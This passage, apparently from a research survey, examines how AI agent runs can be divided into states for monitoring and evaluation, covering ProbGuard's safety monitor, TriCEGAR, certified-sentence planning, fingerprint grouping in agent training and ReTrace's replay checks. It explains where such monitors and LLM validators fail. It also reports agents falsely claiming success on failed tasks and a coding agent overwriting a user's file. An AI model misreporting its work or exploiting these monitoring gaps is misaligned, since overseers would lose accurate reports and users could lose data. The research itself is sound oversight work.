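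Recording actions separately from states turns the chain into an MDP. Pal and Bhattacharya estimate the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s by dividing the number of times this happened by the number of times a was taken in s. If nobody ever re-read the evidence in W, both numbers are zero and the estimate is undefined. They also can't observe what would have happened if an employee had acted differently, so they count a simulated agent's step as correct only if it matches the log, which means a better way to handle an order would count as a mistake.

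Estimating V* from such counts also favors actions that succeeded by luck, because the estimate uses the action with the highest estimated success rate in each state. An action that succeeded the only time it was tried gets an estimated success rate of 100% and ranks above one that worked 95 times out of 100. Smoothing would correct this, but it would also bring back the invented escapes from dead ends.

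Pooling runs from several agents adds some variety. In Cho and colleagues' customer service data, a machine built from one language model's runs could follow 96% to 99% of the steps in another's, so different models mostly make the same moves. Still, a single success by another agent can show that a state is not a dead end, but only if the state is labeled correctly. If R and L share a label, every success from R will count as proof that the overwritten file can be recovered.

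## Can a state be defined by statements that are checked during the run?

Statements checked during the run can define useful states, but these states capture only the differences that the statements cover. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about a situation. With a fixed list of n predicates, the state is the list of their truth values, so there are at most 2ⁿ states. Two runs with the same truth values are in the same state, even if their text differs. Unlike a cluster of recorded steps, such a state has a meaning people can read.

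The predicates "the diagnosis is right" and "the user's uncommitted work is intact" are enough to define the states in the coding example. Both are true in R, only the second is true in W, and the second is false in L. A program can check the second by comparing the files with a copy from the start of the run. The first is harder to check because often nobody can confirm a diagnosis until a fix based on it works.

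### Predicates chosen by experts

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that warns when an agent is likely to do something dangerous. In one of their examples, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. They give up to eight states, one of which is unsafe. The monitor works as follows:

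1. Record runs of the agent and convert every situation into truth values.
2. Count the transitions between states and turn the counts into probabilities. Laplace smoothing applies only to transitions that the experts consider possible.
3. During a new run, compute the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state from the current one. Intervene if it is below a threshold θ.

Ordinary smoothing adds transitions out of states that are really dead ends. The restriction in step 2 prevents this, but only for dead ends that the experts know about in advance. For example, if they declare that a crashed car can't reach its destination, smoothing never adds that transition. The model also describes only this agent's behavior, and it estimates the chance of staying safe, not of completing the task.

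Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Much of the safety gained by stopping runs comes from letting few of them finish. At θ = 0.9, only 13% of runs ended in a completed task or an unsafe outcome. Four fifths of those runs were completions, compared with three fifths without a monitor, so the monitor can partly identify dangerous runs. Warning the agent preserves far more of its usefulness than stopping the run. The agent receives a text with the safety rule, the current state and the predicted danger, and can then change its plan.

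The second test used Apollo, a driving system that runs on neural networks and handwritten rules instead of a language model. The monitor warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, which caused no false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but the false alarm rate on safe runs was 100%.

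### What the error bound covers

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also prove a bound on the model's error. Let p be the true probability of staying safe and p̂ the model's estimate. With enough data,

P(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof has two steps. First, with enough visits to every state, all the estimated transition probabilities are within ε/B of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. Second, a theorem by Bazille and colleagues (2020) limits the error in p̂ to B times the largest error in any transition probability, so the error in p̂ is at most ε. B measures how much small errors can grow, and the required number of visits rises with its square.

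B can be very large if the agent tends to stay in the same state. Suppose that at each step it stays with probability 99.8% and moves to success or failure with probability 0.1% each. Its chance of eventually succeeding is then 50%. If the model overestimates the probability of moving to success by 0.1 percentage points, the estimated chance of eventually succeeding is 67%.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In the driving models, B is between 10⁷ and 10⁸, which makes the bound impractical. Using unsmoothed frequencies reduces the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs, but the guarantee then covers only the one probability that the monitor computes. The experiments used 30 runs per household task or driving scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the results above.

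However many runs there are, the proof assumes that the true process is a Markov chain over the chosen states. If no predicate mentions the overwritten file, R and L merge into one state, for which the earlier calculation gave a success probability of 0.85. More runs would then bring the estimate for L closer to 0.85, although the true value is 0. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of predicates.

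### Predicates learned from logs

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, want to spare developers the work of choosing predicates. Their program learns a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about recorded variables, such as whether the tests passed or whether the agent has written any files. Each situation in the log follows the answers down to a leaf of the tree, and each leaf is a state. At every branch, the program picks the question with the highest information gain about the agent's next tool call:

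gain = H(B) − Σ (|B_b| / |B|) H(B_b).

B is the set of situations at the branch, and B_b is the subset with answer b, where b is yes or no. H is the entropy of the next tool call, which is zero if the agent always makes the same call.

The program then counts how often each tool call leads from each state to each next state, but leaves the choice of tool open. The result is an MDP, and standard software can compute the highest probability of success over all ways of choosing tools. This probability estimates V*, which ProbGuard's chain cannot do, but the estimate covers only tools and outcomes that appear in the log.

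A first tree may still merge situations that behave differently. The proposed remedy comes from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method for verifying hardware and software that Clarke and colleagues published in 2000. In the version for agents, the loop is:

1. Build the model and check whether it has a desired property.
2. If it doesn't, find a path through the model that violates the property.
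3. Look for a recorded run that follows this path. If there is one, the violation is real.
4. If there isn't, treat the path as a product of merging. Split the state responsible, using the question with the highest information gain, and start again.

The loop ends when the property holds, a real violation turns up, no question gains enough information, or the tree reaches a size limit.

Suppose the first tree for the coding example merges R and W into "diagnosis made", and the property is that the agent never fails on the step right after re-reading the evidence. The merged model violates this property because it allows the agent to re-read the evidence, return to "diagnosis made", patch and fail. This sequence doesn't occur in any recorded run, since re-reading leads to R, where the agent doesn't patch. Because the agent acts differently in R and W, a question that separates them has a high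 information gain, and the loop can split the merged state back into R and W if the log contains a suitable variable.

R and L are harder to separate. An agent that hasn't noticed the overwritten file may keep editing and testing in L just as it does in R. The question "is the user's file intact?" then doesn't help predict the next tool call, so the program would never choose it, even if the log contained the answer. The appendix of *TriCEGAR* also mentions predicting whether the run eventually violates the property. If the property is that the run doesn't end in failure, the same question removes 0.36 of the 0.77 bits of uncertainty about the outcome in the merged state. Predicting outcomes therefore suits recoverability better, provided that the goal test detects the loss.

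Clarke's method checks a suspicious path against the program, but *TriCEGAR* checks it only against the log. A path missing from the log may be rare rather than impossible, so a property that holds in the model holds for the recorded runs but not necessarily for future ones.

The refinement loop is also still a proposal. Koohestani and colleagues have implemented the initial tree, the MDP and a detector for unusual runs, but not the splitting of states after a counterexample. They tested the detector on 1,000 normal runs made of random file reads and writes and 1,000 runs with deliberate anomalies. It detected unusual run lengths and unusual ratios of reads to writes, but raised many false alarms about the ratios. They suspect that some states are too coarse and expect refinement to help. They didn't check in this test whether the computed success probabilities are correct.

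### Predicates written by the agent

In the State-Centric Decision Process, which Jeong and colleagues propose as a remedy for the missing state space, the agent writes the predicates itself. Before it acts, it commits to a sentence about how the world should look afterward. The method has four operators:

- **Propose** takes the current state and the goal and writes the next target sentence, such as "The agent's inventory contains a metal pot". Repeating this until the goal is reached produces a plan.
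- **Realize** chooses an action that should make the next sentence true.
- **Validate** compares the new observation with the plan and returns the number of consecutive sentences that are now true.
- **Replan** writes a new plan from the current state after repeated failures on the same sentence.

Only sentences that pass validation become states in the record. If none passes, the agent tries another action for the same sentence. The agent could fail three times before replanning in four of the benchmarks, and 30 times in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The plan for a task like boiling water had 7 sentences, while the reference solution had 36 actions.

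The method did better than the other methods in the comparison on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | State-Centric Decision Process | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Plan a trip under constraints | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| AssistantBench | Answer questions from the web | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| ScienceWorld | Carry out simulated experiments | 59.2 points | 47.9 points |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions in two steps | 58.3% | 54.2% |
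| MuSiQue | Answer questions in two to four steps | 41.4% | 34.2% |

Many of the competing results come from earlier papers that used other models or tools. In TravelPlanner, the program also shows the model only options that already satisfy the constraints in the official evaluation, so this filtering may explain much of the gain. The ScienceWorld comparison is fairer because every method used GPT-4. The lead there was largest on long tasks, with scores of 50.4 against 34.8.

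These results show that checking sentences helps agents complete tasks, but Jeong and colleagues haven't tested the sentences as MDP states. They also haven't used their records to estimate transition probabilities or chances of success. In TravelPlanner, the predicates come from a fixed list and can recur across runs. In ScienceWorld, the model writes new sentences for each run, so somebody would have to decide which sentences mean the same thing before estimating these probabilities.

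### Testing the Markov proposition

Jeong and colleagues also prove a proposition about these records. Let s be the latest certified sentence, p the remaining plan, and h everything that happened before. The probability of the next certified sentence s′ then satisfies

P(s′ | s, p, h) = P(s′ | s, p).

The proof relies on Realize reading only s and the next target, and Validate reading only the plan and the new observation, so that neither brings in anything else from h. This is easy to arrange because the developer controls what the operators read. It is harder to show that the environment's response to an action depends on earlier events only through s and p. The proposition assumes this, although it is most of what a Markov property for agent runs would have to establish.

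Suppose the coding agent's plan has three sentences, "the cause of the bug is known", "the fix is in place" and "all tests pass". In R, the first sentence is certified. The agent then tries a bulk edit that overwrites the user's file without fixing the bug. Validate rejects the edit, so the certified sentence and the remaining plan stay the same. The run is now in L, but its record gives the same state as in R.

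If the next command displays the user's file, its output differs between L and R. The environment's response then depends on something outside s and p, so the assumption is false. If the agent never looks at the file, every output may be the same in both cases. The assumption can then hold, and the certified sentences form a Markov process. But both runs end with "all tests pass", so the run that destroyed the user's work counts as a success.

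Jeong and colleagues argue that leaving the certified state unchanged after a failed attempt preserves the MDP property. But a rejected action has still run on the machine. An action that does damage without making progress is especially likely to fail validation, and when it does, the record contains no transition for the damage.

The implementation also departs from the proof. The program shows Realize a list of earlier failed attempts so that the model doesn't repeat them, which makes the next action depend on more than s and the next target. Adding the list to the state would repair the proof on the agent's side, but the state would then grow toward a full history and rarely repeat.

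### When a language model does the checking

A certified sentence is only as reliable as its validator. In TravelPlanner, ordinary code checks the plan, but the other four benchmarks use a language model for at least part of the validation, usually the same model that proposes the sentences and chooses the actions. The validator's verdict on the goal agreed with the correctness of the final answer 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. In AssistantBench, the program accepts a finding after two rejections as long as it has some content, so the validator may have rejected a certified sentence twice.

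Language models also tend to judge too leniently. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models that judge agents from screenshots and text, and found that some caught only half of the failures. Having the model describe good behavior before judging the run raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points.

An agent's own claim of success is weak evidence too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failed runs in some customer service tasks. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false claims as language-model judges did.

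Where code can read the relevant facts directly, it is more reliable than a language model. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of checks with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. Code agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and a language model agreed on 95. A screenshot can look right even if the agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two, while code reads the cells themselves. But before the code was repaired, it agreed with the humans only 85% of the time. The benchmark also left out 17 tasks with conditions that code couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes.

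Validators do worse when they are given less of the run. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took cases where the validator's verdict was correct with the full record, then hid groups of detailed steps behind a single high-level action. In about 31% of these cases, the validator then gave a wrong verdict or declined to give one. Restoring the hidden detail recovered 85.5% of the verdicts lost across all the ways of hiding it that they tested. This is a concern for the State-Centric Decision Process, because its definition gives Validate only the latest observation and the remaining plan.

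Asking a language model directly whether the run can still succeed could avoid the need to choose predicates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *OSWorld-Pro*, where models and people judged, at each step of a computer task, whether the current subgoal was feasible and whether the agent had completed it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human labels, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning scored 94.3 on completion and 61.9 on feasibility, compared with 97.6 and 91.6 for a second human.

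The model was also too optimistic. Human labelers marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the model marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that it is often unclear whether a subgoal is impossible or whether nobody has found a way to reach it yet. The same problem arises in showing that L is a dead end.

### Losses that no statement mentions

A short list of predicates produces states that recur, so estimating their transition probabilities takes fewer runs than it would with full histories. Mistakes in the model are also easier to correct. If it gives a damaged project the same state as an intact one, people can add a predicate for the damage. But each added predicate can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each state.

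The larger problem is that the predicates can miss a loss nobody anticipated. The Cursor user who lost bibliography entries would have had little reason to list the condition "the uncommitted entries still exist" beforehand. If no predicate mentions the entries, every truth value can stay the same before and after the command that erased them. Recording more runs doesn't fix this.

A broader predicate, such as "nothing has changed except what the task required", would cover some of these losses. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes such a check for training tasks in artificial environments. A program compares the database row by row before and after the run, and a language model judges whether the difference is exactly the intended change. A similar comparison of all the user's files would reveal the overwritten file in the coding example, though nobody had named it in advance.

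This comparison works best when everything that matters is in one database. On an ordinary computer, programs constantly rewrite logs and temporary files, so the judge would have to find the one important difference among many harmless ones. The comparison also misses effects outside the files it covers, such as an email the agent has already sent.

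## How can two moments be recognized as the same state?

A program can recognize two moments as the same state by comparing their records, or by testing whether the same actions lead to the same results from both. Neither method needs a list of predicates written in advance, but a wrong match can make a dead end look recoverable.

### Fingerprints in model checking

Comparing records by fingerprint is an old technique in software model checking, where one program explores every situation that another program can get into and looks for errors. The model checker has to remember which states it has visited, or it would follow loops forever. Storing every state in full can take more memory than a computer has. In 1987, Gerard Holzmann introduced bitstate hashing, which needs only a few bits per state:

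1. Start with a long row of bits, all set to 0.
2. Apply k hash functions to each state the search reaches. Each function turns the state's description into a position in the row.
3. If the bits at all k positions are already 1, treat the state as visited and don't explore it again. Otherwise set them to 1 and continue from this state.

Equal states always get the same positions, so the search recognizes every repeat. But the bits at a new state's positions can all have been set already by other states. The search then skips the new state and anything reachable only through it, and may miss an error.

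If 1% of the bits are 1, the probability of mistaking a new state for an old one with two hash functions is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. Adding a third function raises the share of 1s to about 1.5% but lowers that probability to 0.015³, or about 3 in a million. Dillinger and Manolios (2004) reported in *Fast and Accurate Bitstate Verification for SPIN* that adding a third function to the two then used in Holzmann's model checker SPIN could cut the chance of omitting at least one state from 99% to under 3%.

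Hash collisions hardly matter for agent runs, because there are far fewer moments to store and a program can use longer hashes. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that at least two of a trillion different records share a value is about 4 × 10^−54.

The hard part is choosing what to hash. A model checker works with the complete state of a program, as a list of variable values, but an agent's log mostly contains observations. Hashes also can't show that two states are almost equal, since changing one character gives an unrelated value.

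Go-Explore, a 2019 algorithm for exploring difficult video games, deliberately ignores some detail when comparing moments. It shrinks each screen image to a small grid with a few shades of gray and groups images that become identical into one "cell". It stores a way back to each cell and explores further from there. This keeps the number of cells manageable, but situations in the same cell can differ in ways the small image doesn't show.

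### Grouping equal observations across runs

Researchers who train language-model agents use fingerprints to work out which actions in a long run were good. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, start several runs of the same task from the same situation. Their method, GiGPO, then uses a hash map, a table that a program can search by fingerprint, to find identical environment states in these runs. It collects all the actions that the agent took from each such state and compares their discounted returns:

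R_t = Σ γ^(k−t) r_k, summed over the steps k from t to the end of the run.

Here r_k is the reward at step k, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action gets a positive rating if its return is above the group average.

For example, in one run in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent opens the second product on a page of search results, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product and buys it. In another run, it goes from the same results page to the next one and never finds the right product. If the purchase is the fourth step and earns a reward of 1, then with γ = 0.95 the return is 0.95 for opening the first product, 0.95³ = 0.86 for opening the second, and 0 for going to the next page. GiGPO therefore ranks the three clicks correctly even though nobody has rated them individually.

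Feng and colleagues compared GiGPO with GRPO, which rates only whole runs. GiGPO raised success rates by more than 9 percentage points in WebShop and more than 12 in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

The average return in such a group also estimates how well the agent does from that state. With no discounting and a reward of 1 for success, it would estimate V^π. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates this average for every group and rates an action by subtracting the current group's average from the next group's. An action in a failed run can then get credit if it led to a state from which other runs succeeded.

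In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Three failed runs contained the observation "You arrive at cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is closed." GiGPO's comparison gave all three next actions the same negative rating because all three runs failed. On a scale where success is worth 10, the difference between averages was +0.70 for opening the cabinet, −0.20 for going to one countertop, and −0.24 for going to another.

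Zheng and colleagues match only the text of the current observation, and the matched sentences don't mention the mug. An agent that is holding a heated mug and is almost done may read the same sentences as an agent that hasn't found a mug yet. The method would then put both moments in one group.

### Why matches are common in a text world

In Zheng and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, 81.42% of actions were in groups of eight or more, and only 3.20% had no match. The larger groups contain less independent data than their size suggests, because each group came from only eight runs of one task. In groups of 16 or more, which held 59% of actions, the runs must have visited the same state at least twice on average. All visits in a run share one ending, so 16 visits provide at most eight independent outcomes.

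ALFWorld makes matching states unusually easy. It describes everything in fixed sentences and gives each object a number, and the agent picks from a list of allowed actions. Nothing in its simulated house changes unless the agent changes it. A real terminal, however, prints times, process IDs and temporary file names, which can differ between two runs that have done the same work. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that exact text matching can fail when observations are incomplete, random or paraphrased, or contain irrelevant details that change.

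They also tried a looser rule that matched texts with a similarity of at least 0.9. On familiar kinds of ALFWorld tasks, success fell from 93.0% to 91.1% with their method and from 90.2% to 88.0% with GiGPO. It barely changed on unfamiliar kinds. Similarity is a poor guide because nearly identical texts can describe very different states. The text announcing that cabinet 1 is closed shares 47 of its 49 characters with the text for cabinet 2. A rule that counts matching characters would treat them as the same state, even if only one of the cabinets contains the mug.

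### The same observation after different histories

Matching moments by their current observation also ignores the agent's context, which affects what the agent does next. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters in training. The agents in the study read the current observation together with a short record of recent steps. The researchers compared GiGPO's ratings with those from "Oracle" groups, whose members share both the same observation and the same recent history.

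The ratings differed noticeably, so pooling steps with different histories had biased GiGPO's estimates. Ratings based on whole runs were even further off. But steps that matched in both state and history were rare and their groups were small, so using only these steps would replace the bias with noise.

He and colleagues therefore combine several groups for each step. Group 0 contains all steps with the same current observation. Group k contains those that also share the k observations before it, so each group lies inside the one before. With K as the longest history considered, the rating from group k gets the weight

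w_k = (k + 1)^α / Σ (j + 1)^α, where the sum runs over j from 0 to K.

For K = 2 and α = 1, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the group with the longest shared history counts most. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 90.2% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with this method, compared with 84.8% with GiGPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed about equally well.

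The accompanying proof assumes that the group with the longest shared history has the smallest bias. This is plausible for anything the agent has just read, but not for older events. If the coding agent overwrote the user's file much earlier, adding recent history makes the groups smaller without separating R from L.

How much of the history should match also depends on the question. Estimating V^π requires matching contexts, or at least contexts in which the agent behaves similarly. V* rarely depends on the context, so requiring equal histories would usually separate moments that should count as the same state.

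### Exact and coarse keys

Instead of comparing raw text, a program can extract selected facts and compare those. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, define two such keys for each environment:

| Environment | Exact key | Coarse key |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Task type; location; object in hand; which objects the agent has picked up, processed and placed; whether the light is on | Task type; location; whether the agent is holding an object or has processed one; how many it has placed; whether the light is on; roughly how much of the step budget is left |
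| WebShop | Page; search query; product; selected options | Page; whether the agent has searched and opened a product; roughly how well the product's type, attributes and options fit; whether the price is acceptable |

Both keys also include a list of the subgoals the agent has reached. For example, in two runs of a task to put two rolls of toilet paper in a drawer, the agent reached the same countertop with empty hands, nothing in the drawer and a similar budget. In one of them, it had already found a roll and left it by the toilet. Without the list of subgoals, the coarse key would be the same for both runs.

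The program compares two actions under the exact key if other runs provide evidence about both, and otherwise tries the coarse key. In WebShop, the exact key rarely matches because agents type different queries and open different products. With the smaller of two models, 29% of visits shared an exact key with another of the four runs compared, while 96% shared a coarse key. Across three full training runs, the program accepted 1,990 comparisons, 90.7% of which used the coarse key.

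In ALFWorld, the coarse key did slightly worse than the exact key with the same model, at 69% against 74%. A likely reason is that the coarse key includes the remaining budget and the exact key does not. The exact key can therefore treat an agent with 40 steps left as being in the same state as one with two, although only the first may have time to finish.

Zhang and colleagues found that using both the state and the subgoals raised success rates by 4 to 10 points compared with using the state alone. They also provide some evidence that matched moments are alike. In WebShop, they used half of the runs to predict which of two actions was better, then checked how runs in the other half ended. Only the run with the preferred action succeeded in 1,093 cases, only the other run succeeded in 124, and both had the same outcome in 773.

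So the matches are useful, but they are much weaker evidence about any one state. In 78% of the comparisons, at least one of the actions was evaluated from only one run. Training can tolerate this because each comparison contributes only a little to what the model learns. But a single bad match can give the wrong answer about whether a particular run can still succeed.

The coarse WebShop key also relies on the benchmark's scoring program to judge how well a product fits the request. This is sensible because two products that fit equally well leave the agent in much the same position. But a real shop has no such program, and writing one for another task requires stating the goal in detail.

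### Splitting equal states and merging unequal ones

A fingerprint can wrongly split one state into several because of an irrelevant detail such as a timestamp, or merge different states that look alike. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), whose training method *RELACE* also groups steps by observation, point out that matching observations can come from different hidden states.

Suppose that 100 runs of the coding agent reach R, and the fingerprint includes the time of day. The log then contains 100 different states with one run each. About ten of these runs fail, so about ten states look like dead ends, although none of them is. Removing the time from the fingerprint would combine the 100 runs into one state with a failure rate of about 10%.

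Merging is more dangerous for a claim that a run is recoverable. If R and L share a fingerprint, the successes from R hide the dead end at L, as they did when R and L shared a cluster. Collecting more runs then makes the error look better supported.

A method for comparing records can treat equivalent moments as different states or treat different states as the same, and correcting one error can cause the other. Suppose an agent's approval expires at 11:00. Records from 10:58 and 10:59 may differ only in an irrelevant timestamp, but between 10:59 and 11:01 the agent loses its permission to continue. Whether a detail can be ignored depends on what can happen next, which can't be determined from the recorded text alone.

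### Defining sameness by what happens next

Bisimulation is one of several definitions of state equivalence based directly on what happens next. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. This definition applies lumpability to each action separately and also requires equal rewards.

*BiPACE* (2026) uses bisimulation to guide agent training. According to Zhang and colleagues, it groups steps by the language model's internal features, not by the text of the observation. This could match two paraphrases of the same situation. But if the model hasn't detected that the file was overwritten, it may compute nearly the same features in L as in R, so the method can still group the two together despite the loss.

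Littman and Sutton (2001) took a more radical approach with predictive state representations, which describe a state entirely by predictions about future observations. They define a test as a sequence of actions a₁ … aₙ together with a sequence of observations o₁ … oₙ. The prediction for a test t after history h is

p(t | h) = P(o₁ … oₙ | h, a₁ … aₙ),

the probability of seeing exactly these observations if the agent takes exactly these actions. Two histories lead to the same state if every possible test has the same probability after both.

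There are infinitely many tests, but a finite set of them can be enough. Littman and Sutton showed that for any POMDP with n hidden states, there are at most n core tests q₁, q₂ and so on, whose probabilities determine all the others through a weighted sum:

p(t | h) = Σ m_i p(q_i | h).

The weights m_i depend on the test t but not on the history. A short list of predictions can therefore replace the list of hidden states, which nobody can observe directly.

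In the coding example, one useful test is to print the user's file and see the uncommitted lines. This test succeeds with probability 1 in R and 0 in L, so it distinguishes the two states even if their last observations are identical.

For R and W, by contrast, every fixed sequence of commands has the same results from both if the wrong diagnosis exists only in the agent's context and the agent hasn't changed any files yet. Tests that run fixed sequences compare what the machine would do, which is what V* requires. They can't detect that this agent succeeds far more often from R than from W, because that difference comes from which commands the agent chooses.

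Nobody knows the core tests for an ordinary computer, and an agent that can type any command has an enormous number of tests to choose from. Timestamps are again a problem when comparing observations, since two machines in equivalent states may print different times. A practical method has to choose a few tests and decide which differences in their results indicate different states.

### Replaying the rest of a successful run

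Bang and colleagues base their evaluation method, ReTrace, on this theory. They count an agent that went off track as having returned to an earlier state if the same later actions have the same results from the restored state as from the original one. Matching screenshots aren't enough, because a hidden configuration file may have changed while the screen looks the same.

ReTrace tests a restored state by replaying all the remaining actions of a successful run and checking only whether the task is complete at the end. Checking after every action would require a reliable test for each intermediate state. ReTrace also requires the restored screen to match the original almost exactly, with a score of at least 0.99 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

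The method has three stages:

1. **Collect repeatable runs.** Let an agent attempt tasks and keep its successful runs. Replay the actions of each one three times, and discard the run unless all three replays succeed.
2. **Create an error.** Replay a run up to a chosen moment, which becomes the target. Then instruct the same model to go off track for a few steps, and keep the case if the benchmark's test confirms that the result is wrong.
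3. **Test the return.** Let the agent try to get back to the target within a limited number of steps. Then replay the rest of the original run, check whether it completes the task, and compare the screens.

In the main experiments, the error was usually a single action. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, agents without any instruction to go back returned to the target at these rates:

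| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Three of the agents did worse with more steps, probably because they weren't trying to return to the target. An agent that corrects its mistake and carries on with the task soon moves past it. Its screen then no longer matches the target, and replaying the old actions may repeat work it has already done. ReTrace counts this as a failure even if the agent is about to complete the task.

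When the agents received the target and an explicit instruction to restore it, their success rates rose by an average of 17.9 points across Linux and Windows tasks. The general-purpose models gained the most, while EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, both trained specifically for computer use, gained much less. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back.

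Small differences between the original and restored screens caused some failures after a return. In one case, the agent had to select some text and then align it. The restored screen had the mouse pointer on the alignment button, so the agent clicked the button without selecting the text first. In another, a terminal window covered the font menu, and the agent continued as if the menu were still visible. Replaying recorded actions could miss the difference in pointer position, because the replay moves the pointer to the text anyway. The pointer's position affected the agent because the agent chose its next action from what it saw.

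### How well the verdicts agree with people's

Bang and colleagues also asked 12 people to judge whether agents had restored the target. They compared ReTrace with three alternatives, using 50 cases for each comparison. These are the shares of cases in which people agreed with ReTrace instead of the alternative:

| Alternative | People agreed with ReTrace |
|---|---|
| ReTrace without the screenshot check | 82% |
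| ReTrace without the replay check | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 as the judge | 54% |

ReTrace and the alternative disagreed on every case in the sample, so 50% would be a tie. If we treat each case as one vote, chance alone would usually produce a result between about 36% and 64%. Only the 82% is clearly outside this range, so the comparison doesn't establish that ReTrace is better than asking GPT-5.4. The percentages also don't measure overall accuracy, because the sample leaves out the cases where both methods agreed.

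Two people judged each case, and they gave the same answer 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.45. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because one of the two answers was much more common.

The instructions also favored the screenshot check by making visual similarity the primary signal, although people still had to consider whether the original task could continue. Someone who mainly compares screenshots is unlikely to notice a changed configuration file, so these judgments are a weak test of whether replay detects hidden differences.

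ReTrace requires both of its checks to pass, so it rejects every case where they disagree. People agreed with these rejections 81% of the time, which means that either check alone accepted many situations that people considered different. Loosening the screenshot check's threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 reduced its agreement with people from 57% to 34% in a sample of disputed cases.

### What one replay can establish

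In a deterministic environment, the same actions taken from equal states must give the same results. If actions that succeeded from the original state fail when replayed from the restored state, the two states must differ. If the replay succeeds, the states may still differ in anything that the actions didn't touch or the final test didn't check.

For example, suppose the remaining actions of a successful coding run edit one function and run the tests. Replayed from L, the same actions may fix the bug and pass the tests. If the final test compares the user's file with its original version, the replay fails and exposes the difference. If it checks only the bug, L is mistaken for R. More replays with different actions would catch more differences, but no finite number can rule out a difference that only an untried command would reveal.

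The reasoning also depends on the environment being deterministic, so ReTrace discards runs that don't replay reliably. About 64% of the candidate cases passed this filter. On OSWorld, the share was around 70% for four of the agents but 18% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. ReTrace also leaves out tasks that needed a proxy server or a Google Drive account. In the remaining tasks, the same clicks reliably produce the same results, so the findings may not carry over to live websites and shared services.

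A run can pass three replays without being deterministic. If a replay works 90% of the time, it has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing all three trials. The final replay would still fail one time in ten after a perfect return to the target, and ReTrace would wrongly attribute that failure to the agent.

A successful replay is useful for judging recoverability even if the two states aren't the same. Any success from the restored state shows that it isn't a dead end, provided that the final test covers the whole goal.

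## How exactly can a past moment of a run be restored?

A researcher can exactly restore a past moment only if everything that affects the rest of the run is inside a sandbox, an isolated environment under the researcher's control. The context is easier to restore than the environment, because it is text and a complete log contains it. A researcher can restore the environment in two ways.

### Replay and checkpoints

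One way to restore a past moment is replay, which starts from a fresh copy of the original environment and repeats the recorded actions up to that moment. The language model doesn't run during replay, because the log already contains its outputs. The other way is to load a checkpoint that a program saved during the original run.

Replay needs only a log and a copy of the starting environment, but later moments take longer to rebuild, and every action must have the same effect as before. A checkpoint works even if actions aren't repeatable, but it contains only what the program copied, and the program has to save one at every step someone may want to return to.

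The two methods also affect the outside world differently. If the agent sent an email before the chosen moment, replay sends it again, while loading a checkpoint doesn't. Neither method can take back an email sent after that moment.

In a well-isolated sandbox, replay can be very reliable. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) replayed 11,702 commands to rebuild 708 moments from coding runs on SWE-bench. The return code, a number that shows whether a command reported an error, matched the original in 99.99% of cases. By this measure, 707 of the 708 moments were restored exactly. But a command can return the same code both times and still write different files, so comparing the files would be a stronger test.

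### Why both halves must come from the same step

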